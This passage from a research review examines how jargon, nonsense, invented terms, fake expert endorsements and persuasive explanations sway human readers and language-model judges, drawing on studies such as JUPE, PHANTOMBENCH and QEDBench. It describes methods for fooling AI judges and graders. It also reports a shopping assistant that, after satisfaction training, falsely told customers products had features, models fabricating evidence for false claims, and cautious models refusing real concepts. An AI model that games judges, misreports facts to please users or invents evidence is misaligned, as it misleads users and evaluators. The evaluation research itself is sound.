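None of these experiments varied the prestige of the field that a writer borrows from, so its effect is less clear. Eriksson suggests that people without training in mathematics or neuroscience hold those fields in undeserved awe, but also that they may be impressed by anything they don't understand. The results with made-up words favor the second idea, although the words still sounded like chemistry. Mathematics did not always impress readers, either. The formula that Fernandez-Duque and colleagues added to an explanation of infants' arithmetic was one of several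 additions that raised ratings less than neuroscience did. Eriksson's readers were rating research, though, and an equation may count for more as a sign of careful work than as part of an explanation.

The effect of jargon on credibility also depends on the setting. In the experiment in *How Experts’ Use of Medical Technical Jargon*, lay readers found heavily technical posts more credible than plain ones in a forum for professionals, but less credible in a forum that advised the public. Experts who used more jargon seemed more competent, but less honest and less kind.

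Jargon gave circular explanations a much smaller advantage when readers had to use what they had read. After Cruz and Lombrozo asked some readers a follow-up question that only the complete explanation could answer, the advantage fell from about 0.95 points to 0.55. When other readers had to write their own explanation, it fell from about 1.1 to 0.55. Jargon thus kept about half its effect even after people had discovered that they couldn't explain the phenomenon. In a subset of 374 people, only 22% of the explanations written after reading jargon contained any jargon, but new readers rated those 0.92 points above explanations written after reading plain text. They rated the explanations without jargon almost no higher than those written after plain text.

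Telling readers to be accurate is not a substitute for making them explain. Huang and Wang (2024) tested corrections of misinformation about climate change. Jargon made the corrections less effective when readers had no particular instruction, but more effective when the researchers asked them to focus on accuracy, partly because these readers found the message more credible. This is harmless when the message is true, but a debate judge, who is also trying to be accurate, may find a false message more credible too.

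Few of these experiments ended in a verdict. Stetson University's *You Mean He Ran Away From the Car* (2026) describes a mock-jury study in which legal jargon nudged some people toward a guilty verdict and left jurors less confident in their decisions. The essay attributes this to the difficulty of the language, so the jurors may have been confused rather than impressed. In a debate, an opponent can ask what a term means or what it adds, which puts the judge in much the same position as Cruz and Lombrozo's readers when they faced the follow-up question. Each side had a rebuttal in Liu and colleagues' debates, and jargon still moved an estimated 7.2% of verdicts toward the side that used it, though the shift was small enough to be chance.

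## Impressive-sounding nonsense rated by people and by language models

In the experiments so far, researchers added jargon and equations to explanations or summaries that had some content of their own. Researchers have also left out the content to test the effect of impressive wording alone. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, collected sentences from two websites that string buzzwords together at random. One site uses words from the tweets of Deepak Chopra, the author of *Quantum Healing*, and the other uses a list of profound-sounding New Age words. They produce sentences such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" and "Imagination is inside exponential space time events." Nobody meant anything by these sentences, but they are grammatical, so readers take them as attempts to communicate something. Pennycook and colleagues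 call them pseudo-profound bullshit, after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech meant to impress, without concern for truth.

In the first of four studies, 279 students at the University of Waterloo rated ten of these sentences from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound"). The average was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound, and only 18% of the students gave an average below 2. The students read that the sentences came from "relevant websites" and that they should think about what each one might mean. Nothing in the instructions warned them that the sentences might be meaningless, so many may have assumed that each one had a meaning.

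The third study, with 114 online workers, added meaningful sentences for comparison.

| Kind of sentence | Example | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Motivational | "A wet person does not fear the rain" | 3.05 |
| Random buzzwords and vague tweets | "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty" | 2.72 |
| Mundane | "Newborn babies require constant attention" | 1.44 |

The nonsense scored much closer to the motivational sayings than to the mundane facts. Half of it was real tweets by Chopra, which Pennycook and colleagues had picked for their vagueness. People in the second study found these tweets more profound (2.77) than the random sentences (2.46). The fourth study used only random sentences, and the gap between the nonsense (2.29) and the motivational sayings (3.13) widened. On average, readers could tell the nonsense from the sayings, but they still found it somewhat profound.

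Students gave the nonsense lower ratings if they had a larger vocabulary (a correlation of −0.37) or did better on trick questions that invite a quick wrong answer (−0.33). Skill with numbers was more weakly correlated with ratings (−0.13). People who held religious or paranormal beliefs gave higher ratings, as did people who took sentences like "A rock lives for a long time" literally. These links are moderate, and a correlation of −0.37 accounts for about 14% of the variation in ratings. In *Do people with higher IQ rate pseudo-profound made-up statements as less profound*, Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024) found a similar correlation of −0.28 between IQ and ratings among 672 people.

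Some people may rate nonsense highly because they cannot distinguish it from sense (low discriminability), and others because they rate everything highly (a low acceptance threshold). Pennycook and colleagues found clear signs of a low threshold. People who rated the nonsense highly also tended to rate the motivational sayings highly, and 22 of the 114 workers in the third study found even the mundane facts noticeably more profound than everyone else did. The researchers measured discriminability by subtracting each person's rating of the nonsense from their rating of the motivational sayings. Better reasoners showed a larger difference in the third study (a correlation of 0.23), but in the fourth the correlation was 0.10, which could be chance.

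### Nonsense in the language of physics

A reader can find a sentence profound without believing it, so ratings of profundity are a poor guide to whether readers think it is true. In 2020 another group of psychologists came closer to a judge's task by asking people to rate how truthful statements were, again from 1 to 5. They replaced the central words of physical laws with random entries from a physics glossary. One resulting sentence, which sounded technical but meant nothing, concerned "the total magnetic sublimation through a stiff photon."

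In the two studies that also included genuine laws, about 900 Americans rated the nonsense only slightly less truthful than the genuine laws, with averages of 2.75 and 3.01 on a five-point scale. If the differences between people follow a bell curve, about a third of them found the nonsense at least as truthful as the real physics. This was a difficult test, because the genuine laws were nearly as obscure to the readers as the nonsense. One was a version of the second law of thermodynamics that few people without training could follow. But a lay judge in a debate about physics would face the same difficulty.

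People who believed the nonsense also tended to believe the real laws, with a correlation of 0.62. Some people probably accepted anything that sounded like physics, while others doubted all of it. People who trusted science more tended to rate both slightly higher. In a third study, which included no genuine laws, people who scored better on seven true-or-false science questions, such as whether the center of the Earth is very hot, did not reliably rate the nonsense lower. But seven easy questions can't identify the people who know physics, so the result doesn't show that real training fails to help.

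People who rated the New Age nonsense higher also tended to rate the physics nonsense higher (a correlation of 0.60), although one sounded spiritual and the other scientific. Some readers thus seem open to impressive wording in general.

### GPT-4 and its contemporaries

In *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 and five smaller models the 30 nonsense sentences from Pennycook's second study, along with ten motivational and ten mundane sentences. Each model rated every sentence 20 times on the same scale. GPT-4 rated the nonsense 3.70 on average, close to "definitely profound", while people had rated it 2.56. The table compares each model's ratings with people's.

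| Model | Ratings compared with people's |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Higher for all three kinds of sentence, by similar amounts |
| Llama 2, with and without training on human feedback | Higher, most of all for nonsense |
| Flan-T5, Vicuna | Higher for nonsense only |
| Tk-Instruct | Lower, including for motivational sayings |

GPT-4 rated everything as more profound than people did, but it ranked the statements in the same order, with motivational sayings highest, then nonsense, then mundane facts. Flan-T5 and Vicuna had a worse problem, because they overrated only the nonsense, which narrowed the gap between it and meaningful sentences.

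The nonsense fooled both people and GPT-4, though GPT-4 did worse. Herrera-Berg and colleagues conclude that people, unlike most of the models, recognized it as not profound, because the average human rating was below 3, the middle of the scale. But a rating of 2 on this scale means "somewhat profound", and only 1 means "not at all profound". Pennycook and colleagues interpreted similar averages as a sign that people had largely failed to notice the nonsense.

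GPT-4's ratings of nonsense fell to about the human level when its instructions included one or three nonsense sentences and a note that they were not profound because their words meant nothing together. Its other ratings did not change, and the smaller models improved much less. The people in Pennycook's studies had no such warning, so this version gave GPT-4 an advantage over them. Telling the models to think step by step made no difference, but the test could hardly have detected one, because Herrera-Berg and colleagues had each model answer with a single token, the number itself, and so it could not write out any steps.

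All six models are several generations old, and nobody seems to have published the same test on the models of 2026. The closest work is by Christoph Heilig at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. According to GMA News' *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, he gave OpenAI's GPT models increasingly far-fetched variations of a simple text and asked them to rate the sentences. The models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with reasoning switched on. Literary merit is partly a matter of taste, so a high rating for strange prose is less clearly a mistake than a high rating for false physics.

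A student at the University of Newcastle in Australia studied how language models internally represent impressive-sounding nonsense, using 600 statements, 200 of them genuinely profound quotations. A summary of the project published by the Australian Mathematical Sciences Institute (AMSI, 2026) suggests that models respond more to abstract vocabulary than to depth. If so, a debater could make an argument sound deeper to a model by using more abstract words.

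### Whose judgment is the standard?

Random sentences have no meaning, so researchers know that a high rating for one is wrong. Faults in ordinary prose are harder to establish. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,200 people to judge replies by AI assistants for four faults. Each person checked one reply for one fault, and ten people judged each combination of reply and fault. The table shows their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. It also shows how often a language-model judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, gave the same answer as the majority.

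| Fault | Agreement among people (alpha) | Model matched the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric: flowery language without substance | 0.18 | 70% |
| Paltering: true statements that mislead | 0.11 | 70% |
| Weasel words: vague qualifiers | 0.03 | 83% |
| Unverified claims | 0.18 | 90% |

Empty rhetoric is the closest of the four to technical dressing, and people barely agreed on where it occurred. The majority judgment of ten people is more reliable than one person's. By the standard formula for averaging raters, an alpha of 0.18 gives a group reliability of about 0.69, which is usable, but an alpha of 0.03 gives only about 0.24. The model's 83% match on weasel words therefore means little. When at least eight of the ten people agreed, the model's answer always matched theirs, but those were presumably the easy cases.

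Liang and colleagues then showed 300 other people the model's verdicts and reasons. They agreed with the model 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the fault, although people judging alone had hardly agreed with one another. Some may have noticed a real fault only once the model pointed it out. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the verdict first probably also swayed people. The experiment didn't test wrong verdicts, so it can't show how many people would have accepted a bad explanation.

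Training on human approval may make models both more credulous and less truthful. Herrera-Berg and colleagues found that Llama 2 rated every kind of sentence as more profound after such training, though they compared only one pair of models. Liang and colleagues tested a shopping assistant built on Llama 3 in cases where it had no information about a feature the customer wanted. It told the customer that the product had the feature in 20.9% of these cases before training for user satisfaction and in 84.5% afterward.

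### Invented terms and invented experts

Besides arranging real words into meaningless sentences, a debater could make up a technical term. *BullshitBench*, a public test of how models react to nonsense, includes this among its 13 techniques, which also include naming a plausible framework that doesn't exist and applying a real mechanism where it doesn't belong. It has 100 nonsensical prompts from software, finance, law, medicine and physics, and three language models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, grade the replies. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reported that, before the third quarter of 2025, models from every developer accepted the nonsense at least half the time. Toward the end of that year, Anthropic's Claude models began to object more than 70% of the time, well ahead of GPT and Gemini. Only one of the three graders is a Claude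 model, so a grader's preference for its own family is unlikely to explain a large lead.

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, made up 62,411 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, including "hemophilia lymphoma" and "pericline circuit". They discarded any that appeared in a collection of more than two trillion tokens of text, mostly from the web. They asked 21 models about the rest and counted every reply that didn't decline to answer as a hallucination. The results depended heavily on how the question was worded. The table shows the share of invented terms that models treated as real when asked whether the term exists and when asked what it means.

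| Model | Asked whether it exists | Asked what it means |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2.4% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9.4% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.7% | 33.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% |

Asking what a term means presupposes that it exists, and the models often accepted this. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the existence of almost every invented term, but explained about a third of them when asked what they meant. A debate judge is in much the same position as a model asked what a term means, because the debater uses the term as if everyone knew it.

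Larger models did not reliably do better. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 explained 51% of the invented terms, while the 8-billion-parameter version explained 26%. Specialist training had mixed results. A medical version of Gemma hallucinated about half as often as the general version on medical terms, but a legal version of Mistral hallucinated on 90% of legal terms, compared with 64% for the general version. Training in the relevant subject helped these models less consistently than it had helped people.

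Three of the most cautious models, including Qwen 3 8B, also declined more often to answer about common concepts that do exist. Part of their success therefore comes from a stricter threshold, and a judge with that threshold would reject more sound arguments that contain unfamiliar terms. The scoring may also be a little harsh. One invented term was "levamisole dermatitis", which a doctor could reasonably take to mean skin inflammation caused by levamisole, a drug known to damage the skin. The largest system tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have overtaken, and Jung and Gonen note that chatbots with web search often avoid the error because the search finds nothing on the invented term.

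An invented expert can also act as a credibility cue, even partway through a conversation that has been accurate until then. In *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)*, Baxi (2025) had GPT-5.1 interview nine models about textbook ideas such as natural selection and Newton's second law. GPT-5.1 asked for the central idea, an example and a checkable detail, then in the fourth turn asked the model to comment on something fictitious, such as the views of a "Professor Eleanor Vance" or the "Mercer-Higgins exception" in ethics. Three language models, including GPT-5.1, scored each reply for accuracy from 0 to 1. The reply to the fiction scored below 0.5 in about 18% of the conversations.

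Baxi's overall ranking of the models is misleading. It puts o4-mini first and labels GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 "brittle", yet 14% of o4-mini's answers were fluent but inaccurate, compared with 4% of GPT-5's and 1.5% of Claude Haiku's. The ranking formula divides by a model's accuracy in its less coherent replies, so accuracy there lowers the score. Baxi reports a correlation of −0.817 between accuracy in the fourth turn and the overall score, and takes it as evidence that catching fabrications is the key to robustness. But an accuracy of 1 is perfect, so the negative correlation means that models more accurate about the fiction tended to rank lower. The scores for single replies are more useful than the ranking, although no person checked them. A model that plays along may also be cooperating with the interviewer without having formed any view about whether the professor exists.

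Nobody in these tests argues against the nonsense. In a debate, an opponent could ask whether the term exists, a question Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly 97% of the time. But the debater who made up the term could reply that it is standard in the field, and a judge without web search would have to choose between two confident claims. No model in these tests had to keep saying a term was made up while someone insisted it was real.

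## Language-model judges shown explanations for wrong answers

Wrong answers usually reach a judge with reasons attached, and in a debate one side's task is to supply them. The tests with made-up terms left this out, since nobody in them was defending a claim. Cai and colleagues built JUPE, a set of questions about images, to measure how these explanations affect judges. The image, question and answer stay the same, and only the explanation changes.

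### Ordinary explanations

The main part of JUPE has 180 questions about charts, medical images and pictures that often lead models to report things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini answered 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly, and also wrote the explanations, each 80 to 100 words long. Fourteen language-model judges then saw each image, question and answer, with no answer key, and picked one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct".

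Three kinds of explanation argued for the answer. The first was a plain justification, which GPT-5.4 mini wrote after being given the answer to defend. The second was the chain of reasoning that had led it to the answer. For the third, it rewrote that chain using one of 41 persuasive techniques, such as compliments, expert endorsement or threats. Cai and colleagues also tested two kinds of text that gave the answer no support. The empty explanation was a general passage about examining the image carefully and weighing its details, which could fit any question. The borrowed explanation was a chain of reasoning about a different question from the same domain. The table shows averages over the 14 judges.

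| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Change in c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | | |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Chain of reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive rewriting | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Empty explanation | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Borrowed explanation | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

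A plain justification raised the false acceptance rate from 57.6% to 70.3%. The judges also accepted more right answers, so their overall accuracy fell only from 58.3% to about 56.5%. One judge, Gemma 3 27B, became more accurate overall while catching fewer wrong answers. When a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, it accepted that answer 36% to 39% of the time after a supporting explanation was added. It did so 10% of the time with the empty explanation, which gives an idea of how much verdicts vary anyway.

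This looks like a lower acceptance threshold rather than a loss of discriminability (d′), although the estimate of d′ is imprecise. For the plain justification, the 95% interval for the change in d′ runs from −0.16 to +0.26. The average rejection rates imply a d′ of only about 0.5 without any explanation, so a loss of nearly a third remains possible. Even no change would be a poor result, because the judge could check the explanation against the image, and a false step in the defense of a wrong answer should have made that answer easier to catch.

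The step-by-step form added little. Judges' rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 13.8 points when they saw a chain of reasoning and by 12.7 points when they saw a plain justification. But the two kinds of text were about equally long and easy to read, so this comparison can't show what effect a formal derivation would have.

The effect also differed greatly between judges. The eight open models, which have between 2 and 32 billion parameters, rejected 46.1% of wrong answers without an explanation and 25.0% with a plain justification. The six commercial models rejected 37.4% without an explanation, 35.9% with a plain justification and 32.8% with a chain of reasoning. Two of the six account for much of this resilience. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without an explanation and between 63.5% and 67.7% with one. Its threshold rose by the same small amount whether the explanation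 supported the answer or was empty, so the content seems to have had little effect on its judgments.

GPT-5.6 Luna rejected 28.1% of wrong answers when shown no explanation and up to 39.3% when shown one, and it became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Part of that improvement also appeared with the empty explanation, and a ten-point rise is only about ten answers out of 96. On a second set of questions, about objects in everyday photographs, supporting explanations lowered Luna's rejection of wrong answers from 75.0% to about 70%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro still rejected more than 90%. Cai and colleagues ran every commercial judge at the lowest reasoning setting its developer offers, so the models might do better at higher settings.

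Knowing the subject reduces the effect of persuasive explanations on a judge but does not remove it. GPT-5.4 mini wrote deliberately wrong answers to 70 easy questions, with persuasive explanations. The judges could answer 93.2% of these questions themselves. They rejected 83.7% of the wrong answers without the explanations and about 77% with them. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question correctly on its own, yet it accepted about six percentage points more of the wrong answers when they came with explanations.

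Two details of the experiment matter for training against such a judge. When Cai and colleagues merged the answer and explanation into a single response, as models usually do, explanations raised the ratings of wrong answers by 20 to 23 points out of 100, compared with about 14 when the two were separate. On the photographs, drawing a red box around the object named in the answer lowered rejection of wrong answers further than the plain justification already had, from 57.5% to 50.3%. The box marked where the named object was, even when it was the wrong object. This apparent visual evidence swayed the judges, whereas brain images had done little to further persuade human readers.

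### Borrowed vocabulary and empty phrases

The borrowed explanation is JUPE's best test of whether technical vocabulary alone can make an answer convincing. In one case, an answer about countries' income per head came with reasoning about Tajikistan's share of a disease burden. The explanation still used the terms and style of chart reading, but it described the wrong chart. Borrowed explanations made all 14 judges more inclined to reject answers. The judges rejected more than half of the correct answers, although their instructions asked only whether the answer was correct. They seem to have treated a bad explanation as evidence of a wrong answer.

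Difficult wording didn't help persuade the judges either. The empty explanation required about 17 years of schooling to read, according to a standard formula based on word and sentence length, while the others required 10 or 11. The empty explanation moved the judges slightly toward rejection.

This appears to contradict the experiments in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations more satisfying to people, but the two designs differ in an important way. The human readers saw an explanation of the finding, good or circular, with a sentence about the brain added. The judges in JUPE saw only a text that led to some other conclusion, with no explanation of the answer. People would probably have found those texts unconvincing too. When Cai and colleagues asked four people to rate a sample of the texts for coherence from 1 to 5, both the empty and the borrowed explanations averaged about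 1.9, and the supporting ones about 4.5.

People also found irrelevant detail appealing mainly when it seemed related to the subject. Eriksson's unrelated equation still raised ratings, which is harder to reconcile with the JUPE result, but the equation was one sentence at the end of a coherent summary. Cai and colleagues did not run the equivalent test on a language model, which would add one borrowed technical sentence to a plain justification. Their controls show that vocabulary cannot replace an argument, but it is still unknown whether it can strengthen one.

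Three language models rated how much rhetoric each of 41 persuasive techniques added, and the ratings did not correlate with how many wrong answers the judges accepted. Threats, the most rhetorical technique, lowered rejection of wrong answers by 15.2 points. Packing the text with information, the least rhetorical, lowered it by 14.4 points, and appeals to positive emotion had the smallest effect, at 9.1. Packing in information ranked near the top, but the differences are small and the most effective techniques varied widely between judges. Adding information also lowered rejection of right answers by 12.4 points, so it did not particularly favor wrong answers.

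The rewritten explanations all kept the original's reasoning and length, and GPT-5.4 mini was told not to invent visual details. That probably explains why they performed about equally well and no better than a plain justification. It also means that the information-dense technique lacked the invented statistics that a dishonest debater would use.

### Scholarly words with the content held fixed

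*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a cleaner test of vocabulary, which changes the words of an answer but not its content. The study covered seven kinds of cue, using seven judges and 4,500 questions from nine sets. For one cue, a language model added a few neutral, scholarly terms to each answer. For another, it inserted a plausible academic citation. Other cues left the answer unchanged and attached a note, for instance that most reviewers had liked it. The judges scored each version from 1 to 10.

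Across the seven cues, those designed to make an answer look worse, such as a note that an outdated model had written it, lowered scores more than those designed to make it look better raised them. This fits the results from JUPE, where the borrowed explanation had by far the largest effect of any text. However, the cues were very different from one another, so this pattern does not measure the effect of scholarly words.

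Xu and colleagues also examined the internal activity of three of the judges and found that each type of cue shifted it in a consistent direction. Adding that shift made a judge score an unaltered answer as if it carried the cue, and subtracting it restored the original score. Random shifts of the same size had at most about a tenth of the effect. A simple monitor that tracked these directions could predict when a judge was about to mark an answer down unfairly, even on kinds of question it had not seen before, and did so considerably better than a monitor that read only the text.

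*Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) compares ChatGPT's scores for the abstracts of research papers with expert scores from the Research Excellence Framework, which grades research at British universities. In several subjects, ChatGPT gave higher scores to abstracts with longer words. The correlation between its scores and word length was 0.21 in philosophy, 0.19 in history and about 0.15 in education and in English literature. The experts' scores had little or no correlation with word length, or a slightly negative one.

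A correlation of 0.21 accounts for about 4% of the variation in scores. The comparison with experts is also uneven, because the expert scores are averages for whole departments. These averages blur the differences between papers, so they would correlate only weakly with the wording of any one abstract even if the experts did favor long words. Longer words may also go with better papers for reasons unrelated to style. The result is a reason to run an experiment that changes only the words, since the correlation alone can't show that long words raise scores.

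### A claim of expert approval

Mathematics is a good test of credibility cues because praise for a solution doesn't change whether it is correct. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write wrong solutions to problems from six collections, ranging from school arithmetic to college mathematics. The errors included miscalculations, faulty logic and misused notation. They then added seven kinds of persuasive wording and asked 14 judges to score each solution from 0 to 5.

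Most of the wording was not technical. The most effective kind, on average, suggested that the judge had given high marks to similar work before. Appeals to authority are closer to technical jargon used for show, since they rely on a field's standing without adding to the argument. Each was a single sentence claiming that a mathematics expert had checked or helped with the solution. For the four judges that Hwang and colleagues examined most closely, such a sentence raised the average score in 18 of 24 combinations of judge and collection. The average gain was 2.49% in those 18, which is less than a tenth of a point, and about 1.5% across all 24.

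The judges differed much more than these averages suggest. The table gives each judge's average change over the six collections.

| Judge | Average change in score | Collections where the score rose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +4.6% | 6 of 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | +0.5% | 3 of 6 |
| GPT-4o | −1.0% | 1 of 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | −2.7% | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +12.0% | 6 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.5% | 1 of 6 |
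| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.3% | 3 of 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.8% | 3 of 6 |
| Qwen 2 7B | +3.8% | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1B | +8.6% | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | +5.4% | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +3.4% | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | +1.4% | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +0.9% | 5 of 6 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini mostly gave a wrong solution a lower score when it claimed an expert's approval, which is sensible because the claim was unsupported. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the gain from such claims shrank steadily with model size, from 8.6% to 0.9%, though Hwang and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are no safer against persuasion may be true of the seven kinds of wording taken together. The Llama models show no such trend, and the smallest one's large average gain comes mainly from one collection, where its score rose by 53%.

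It is hard to tell from the scores whether the judges took the wrong solutions to be correct. Without persuasive wording, these solutions already scored between 2.45 and 4.40 out of 5, partly because the judges had instructions to reward clarity and completeness as well as correctness. Hwang and colleagues didn't test correct solutions with the same wording, so we can't tell whether it made the judges more lenient toward all solutions or worse at telling right from wrong.

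They ran one comparison that resembles a debate verdict, in which Qwen 2.5 14B saw two solutions to each of 100 problems and chose the more correct one or declared a tie. One set of solutions won 36% of the comparisons when neither set had added wording, and 41% when it alone claimed an expert's approval. The other set's share went from 41% to 40%, so the gain came almost entirely from ties. With 100 problems, a five-point shift could be chance. In JUPE, expert endorsement lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by 13.9 points and an appeal to authoritative sources lowered it by 11.8, while a plain justification lowered it by 12.7. Invoking an authority therefore seems to add little once a judge has an argument to read.

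### Invented facts and figures

A dishonest debater can also make up technical evidence, which differs from technical dressing because it would support the answer if it were true. In *Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the language model DeepSeek-R1 invented facts to support false claims. To support the claim that oxygen is not the most abundant element in the Earth's crust, it made up a research project with a scientific-sounding method and a precise but false percentage for silicon. Other models then combined the invented facts with true ones from Wikipedia to write arguments, each built around one of ten logical fallacies. The resulting collection, LoFa, has 1,952 questions and about 19,500 sets of arguments.

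The models in this experiment answered questions rather than judging answers. Shen and colleagues first checked that a model knew the right answer and kept it when someone merely asserted the false one. They then presented up to three arguments for the false answer, all using the same fallacy, and repeated the question after each. The table shows how often the model had not switched to the wrong answer after the third argument, averaged over the four question sets.

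| Model | All ten fallacies | Appeal to authority | Equivocation | Circular reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.8% | 58.5% | 26.4% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.4% | 71.6% | 20.3% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77.2% | 80.1% | 29.4% | 93.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.7% | 40.4% | 55.6% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 66.9% | 79.5% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.4% | 80.1% | 86.8% | 92.6% |

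Appeals to authority are the arguments most like technical evidence. The published example about the Earth's crust cites invented scientists, an analysis of thousands of samples and a false percentage. These arguments were the most effective against both GPT models, and about 60% of the time they made GPT-3.5 Turbo abandon an answer it otherwise got right. Shen and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback made the GPT models defer to whatever the conversation contains, but did not test this.

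The Llama models, by contrast, fell for equivocation more often than for any other fallacy. An equivocating argument needs no technical detail. It changes the meaning of a word partway through, for example by redefining "abundant" so that oxygen bound up in minerals no longer counts. Larger Llama models resisted the ten fallacies better on average, but they were almost no better at resisting equivocation.

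Shen and colleagues never presented the invented facts alone, so we don't know how much of the effect the facts caused. All ten kinds of argument drew on the same facts, yet the largest Llama model kept its right answer in 29% to 93% of cases, depending on the kind of argument. The form of the argument evidently mattered a great deal, although some arguments may have used more of the invented facts than others. The test is also easier than judging a debate in one respect, because every model began with the right answer, which a debate judge often doesn't know.

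### Warnings and solving the problem first

If explanations mainly lower a judge's threshold, telling the judge to be stricter should undo some of their effect. Cai and colleagues tested this instruction and four other one-sentence instructions on ten of their judges, using the persuasive explanations.

| Condition | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40.2% | 22.5% |
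| Explanation, no extra instruction | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Be conservative in accepting answers | 30.4% | 14.3% |
| Work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarize the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

Asking judges to be cautious worked best and recovered about six of the 16 lost points. About three quarters of that gain came from Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 12B, whose rejection rates for wrong answers each rose by over 20 points. The other eight judges improved by two points on average. Warnings that the explanation might mislead had almost no effect.

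Telling the judge to solve the problem first may be a stronger remedy, since it could then compare its own answer with the one it is judging. This was a weak test of the idea, though, because the instructions also told the judge to reply with a single letter, which left no room to write out a solution. Six open models could reason in writing before their verdicts, but they weren't told to solve the problem independently. Explanations then raised their ratings of wrong answers by 10 to 12 points out of 100, slightly less than the usual 14. But written reasoning had already raised those ratings by about six points when there was no explanation, so wrong answers with explanations were rated no lower than they were without the reasoning.

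Hwang and colleagues found that asking Qwen 2.5 14B to think step by step tended to increase the effect of persuasive wording, because the judge repeated that wording when justifying its score. A direct instruction to ignore attempts at persuasion reduced the effect of some kinds of wording but not others.

Step-by-step reasoning did help GPT-4 in one of Shen and colleagues' question sets. For most fallacies, the model kept the right answer 7 to 13 percentage points more often, but for appeals to authority it did so about two points less often. This difference makes sense, because careful thought can reveal the gap in a circular argument but not that a named scientist doesn't exist or that nobody collected the samples.

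## Flawed proofs graded by language models

A judge can't tell from an argument alone whether a named scientist exists, but can check a mathematical proof from what is on the page. A flawed proof can still look correct. For example, if a and b are equal and nonzero, multiplying a = b by a gives a² = ab, and subtracting b² gives a² − b² = ab − b². Factoring turns this into (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b). Dividing by a − b appears to leave a + b = b, which means 2b = b, and dividing by b gives 2 = 1. The division by a − b is invalid because a − b is zero.

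Five of these six steps are valid on their own, but the fourth divides by a − b, which is zero, so the steps after it prove nothing. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) calls such an argument "locally valid but globally unsound". A judge who gave marks for notation, layout and individually correct steps would give this proof nearly full marks. When Cai and colleagues attached explanations to short answers, the judge could still compare the answer with an image. A proof has no separate answer to check, so the judge has to assess the argument itself.

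### False statements with polished proofs

*QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) collected 272 university-level problems from ten areas of mathematics and had five models write more than 1,300 proofs. Forty-eight experts with doctoral-level training spent over 1,000 hours scoring the proofs from 0 to 1. A proof passed if it scored 0.9 or more, which allowed at most a small oversight, and the experts passed 67.7%. Seven language models then scored the same proofs. The table covers three of these seven models, and its last three columns are calculated from the published pass rates.

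| Judge | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs failed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.0% | 8.7% | 1.67 | −0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.6% | 12.3% | 1.42 | −0.45 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.8% | 2.5% | 1.30 | −1.32 |

Llama 4 Maverick passed three quarters of the flawed proofs, mainly because its acceptance threshold was very low. It was only slightly worse than DeepSeek-V3 at telling flawed proofs from sound ones. GPT-5.2 Pro agreed with the experts most closely, but about one in six of the proofs it passed was flawed.

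These rates overstate how often the judges passed worthless proofs, because "flawed" includes a proof with a single isolated mistake, which the experts scored at 0.75. The experts' scores are also imperfect, as when one expert gave 0.75 to an impossible construction while commenting, "The solution is wrong." The judges were most generous in combinatorics, where Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.36 above the experts on average. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored about 0.15 below the experts, apparently because the models penalized routine steps that experts take for granted.

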